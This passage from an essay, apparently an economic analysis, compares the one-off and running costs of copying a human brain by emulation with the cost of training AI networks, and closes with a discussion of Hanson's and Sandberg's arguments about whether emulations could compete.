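The next table adds a small allowance for fitting to the scan: $100 million for a million laboratory measurements and $100 million for one mouse brain at E11 Bio's target price. This brings the total one-off cost to $4.2 billion.

| Training cost avoided | Saving left after $4.2 billion | Break-even, one emulation | Break-even, 1,000 emulations |
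|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's final run, $800 million | none | never | never |
| Grok 4 with all research, $8 billion | $3.8 billion | 11 years | 4 days |
| Cotra's short-horizon median, $5.6 trillion | $5.6 trillion | 16,000 years | 16 years |
| Evolution anchor, 5.6×10^22 dollars | 5.6×10^22 dollars | 1.6×10^14 years | 1.6×10^11 years |

"Never" means that the emulation costs more from its first hour. This happens in the top row because the scan alone costs five times as much as the training run. The same comparison in FLOP put copying ahead for the first 26 years. Counting only computation makes copying look cheaper than it is, because it leaves out nearly all of the scan's price.

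The second row favors copying, because it includes a whole company's research in the cost of Grok 4, but only one mouse and one successful round of experiments in the cost of the emulation. If an electron-microscope scan cost $100 billion or more, the second row would become "never" too.

### How far the answer could move

The running cost depends most on the level of biological detail. If an emulation had to track the concentrations of metabolites, at 10^25 FLOP/s, the computation used to train Grok 4 would run it for only 50 seconds. If a population model were enough, at 10^15 FLOP/s, the emulation would need no more computation to run than the network. Copying would then be cheaper for any amount of work, as long as scanning and fitting cost less than training. But a model that coarse would probably leave out whatever made the person worth copying.

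Cheaper hardware could offset some of the cost of the additional detail, though past forecasts of when this would happen have been too optimistic. AI Impacts quotes dates from the 2008 roadmap for when $1 million would first buy enough processing power. On the faster trend, for supercomputers, the dates were 2019 for a spiking network, 2033 for electrophysiology and 2044 for metabolites. On the slower trend, for ordinary computers, they were 2042, 2068 and 2087. In 2026, $1 million rents 57 H100s for a year. Even at their advertised speed, these provide only about one-eighteenth of the 10^18 FLOP/s needed for the spiking network, so the 2019 date was at least seven years too early.

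So far, we have assumed that an hour of emulation and an hour of network time produce the same amount of work. For writing, this is a reasonable starting point. A V3 session produces about 34 tokens a second. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for every 500 of answer, the answer appears at 1.6 tokens a second. That is a little over one word a second, which is about what Cotra considers a good typing speed.

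If an emulation did *k* times as much useful work per hour as a network, its effective running rate would be *e*/*k*. An emulation running at 6×10^17 FLOP/s would have to do 600 times as much work per hour as a network running at 10^15 FLOP/s to use the same compute for the same work. To match a frontier agent's dollar cost for the same work, it would have to do 3,000 to 20,000 times as much per hour. Few people are that much more productive than a system that can do their job at all.

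Unlike a network agent, an emulation also needs sleep and probably time off. If it works eight hours a day but runs for 24, each working hour costs three times as much as an hour of running it. Hanson's short-lived copies, which start rested, would avoid most of this extra cost.

A network may be unable to do the job, however long it runs. Someone would then have to train a better one, so the relevant cost is the cost of that training.

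The compute needed to train a network depends on the kind of work it will do. Cotra guessed in 2020 that networks trained on tasks that give feedback within minutes could take over or greatly speed up at least 5% of paid work. Her examples included customer service calls, scheduling, copy-editing and routine programming. Developers have since trained networks that do much of this work, using far less compute than her median estimate of 10^31 FLOP for short-horizon training.

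Running a company for 20 years is different, because it may take years to find out whether a decision was right. If training a network for such work took 10^38 FLOP, Cotra's long-horizon median, copying an experienced manager would in theory save an enormous amount of computation. But the progress of networks since 2020 suggests her figure may be much too high.

### What falling prices change

Chips that improve by about 49% a year help emulations and networks alike, so the ratio between their running costs stays about the same. To catch up, emulations would need improvements that networks don't share.

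Recent improvements have mostly favored networks. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI estimates 13-fold. Using that estimate, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) finds that AI performance got cheaper faster than electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing ever did. DNA sequencing is probably the most hopeful precedent for brain scanning, since it also began as slow laboratory work and was later automated. But even if scanning got cheaper as fast as sequencing did, it would not match the recent rate for networks.

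Hardware makers are also designing for neural networks. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents. Some of this improvement could help emulations, because they are also limited by memory and the links between chips.

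Frontier training runs are getting larger, so the break-even times against them are getting longer. The forum post with the estimate of 1.3×10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model projects about 2×10^28 FLOP for a 2028 model. An event-driven emulation would take more than 1,000 years to use that much. But the 2028 model will presumably be able to do more than the 2026 one, and for any particular job, the emulation should still be compared with the smallest training run that produces a good enough model.

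The strongest argument that emulations could be cheaper is that they will probably arrive late. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 futures in which emulation becomes possible once researchers have the necessary hardware, scanner and neuroscience. He drew the arrival date of each of these three requirements from a range of guesses. Hardware came last in 56% of the futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Among the futures in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064.

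If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first project can barely afford one emulation. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, chips will have become cheaper by then, and there may be enough computing power to run many copies at once. Sandberg calls this overshoot and measures it as the number of emulations that $1 million can run. He thinks an emulation starts to compete with human workers when it costs roughly $1 million. In a quarter of the futures where scanning or neuroscience came last, $1 million could run billions of emulations, though he is unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases.

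2026 looks more like Sandberg's late-neuroscience case than his late-hardware case. The New Carlisle data center cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the 20,000 to 40,000 chips needed for one moderately detailed emulation would cost $1–2 billion. Sandberg assumed project budgets of up to $1 billion, so a project at the top of his range could nearly afford the hardware already, but it would lack a scan to run and knowledge of the learning rules.

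At 49% a year, it would take 17 to 19 years for the price to fall from $1–2 billion to $1 million, and longer if memory keeps improving more slowly than processing. That would still be well before 2064.

### Where copying wins

Copying is cheaper than training whenever:

**T > F + S + N × t × (e − n)**

Copying a brain is most likely to be cheaper than training a network when the job is small. With one-off costs of $4.2 billion, using one emulation for a year is cheaper if training a network for the same work would cost more than about $4.6 billion. For 1,000 emulations over the same year, training would have to cost more than $354 billion. Copying therefore suits work that needs few workers and is very hard to train a network for, which is nearly the opposite of the mass labor force that Hanson imagined.

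A training cost near the evolution anchor would also satisfy the condition, for any number of workers that the world's chips could run. But nobody would pay 5.6×10^22 dollars, or even $5.6 trillion, to train a network. If training is that expensive, employers will hire people instead, so an emulation has to be cheaper than a person. A senior professional costs $200 an hour, while an hour of the emulation's own time costs at least $8,000, even at five times human speed.

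Having many copies does help emulations compete with human workers. Suppose running an emulation someday costs $100 for each hour of work and the job pays $200. Recovering $4.2 billion would then take 42 million hours, which is 21,000 years of full-time work for one emulation but 21 years for 1,000 of them.

A simpler brain model would make emulation more competitive with both rivals, because it would reduce *e* and, if it also needed less memory, the number of chips. If neuroscientists found that they could leave out most of the biological detail without changing how a person thinks, running costs might fall far enough for the one-off costs to determine which option is cheaper.

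The case for copying a brain depends least on these estimates when somebody wants one particular person. Training cannot recover memories that were never written down, so no cheaper network could take the emulation's place. While the person is alive, an employer can hire them for much less than an emulation costs. After they have died, emulation might be the only option, at $4.2 billion plus $350 million a year, and whether it is worth that price no longer depends on the cost of labor.

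### Could emulations compete with AI?

The 2026 LessWrong post on emulation argues that they would not, starting from prices like the ones above. It estimates that a 2,000-word memo costs a few cents from a frontier model, whereas an emulation would spend several hours on it at $40,000 an hour, roughly a million times as much. It also points out that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead serve 1,250 to 2,500 model instances, at 8 to 16 chips each. That count understates the gap, because many sessions can share a server. At 1.4 agents per H200, 20,000 chips would run 28,000 agents.

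More fundamentally, the post argues that the brain is a poor design for a computer to run. Evolution had to build with cells and chemistry, and much of the brain does things that have little to do with office work, such as controlling the body. An emulation has to include these functions, which an engineer starting from scratch could leave out. A compressed version that still thought like the original would probably keep some of the inefficiency.

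A brain runs on about 20 watts, but a copy would lose that efficiency. At New Carlisle's ratio of 1.1 gigawatts to 700,000 H100-equivalents, an emulation on 40,000 chips would draw about 63 megawatts, three million times as much as a brain. In most of Sandberg's simulated futures, an emulation likewise required far more energy than a living brain.

Finally, according to the post, AI that can do most human work will probably arrive before emulations do. AI good enough to help build an emulation would be unlikely to stop improving at that point.

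Hanson wrote his essay 32 years before the post, but it contains a good reply. He never claimed that emulations would beat computers at everything, and he expected computers to do better than people "on many specific tasks". He still thought that "human intelligence continues to be very productive" might describe the economy as a whole. His test was whether output would drop substantially if there were substantially less human labor. If so, people are still doing something that machines can't replace.

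On this view, the price of a memo doesn't matter. If networks do 95% of a project for almost nothing but the remaining 5% needs a person, that 5% limits how much anyone can produce, and the pay for it could rise well above today's wages. Emulations would compete for this work with people, who take two decades to raise. The Extropy essay adds that very expensive uploading or very few volunteers would slow the displacement of other workers by uploads but not prevent it, because the copies could borrow the money for their own hardware and repay it from their wages.

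Sandberg's overshoot strengthens this reply. The $40,000 an hour is a 2026 price, and nobody expects to emulate a human that soon. If the neuroscience takes until the 2060s, running an emulation might by then cost less than a human salary. Its owners wouldn't care that a network cost even less if the network couldn't do the job.

However, the reply holds only if hardware becomes about a thousand times cheaper, which could happen in about two decades, and networks still can't do some valuable work by then. Hanson could take the second condition for granted in 1994, when AI was progressing slowly, but by 2026 it had become much harder to defend. It also becomes less likely to hold the longer emulation takes, because developers can spend the decades before chips are cheap enough training networks to do the remaining work.
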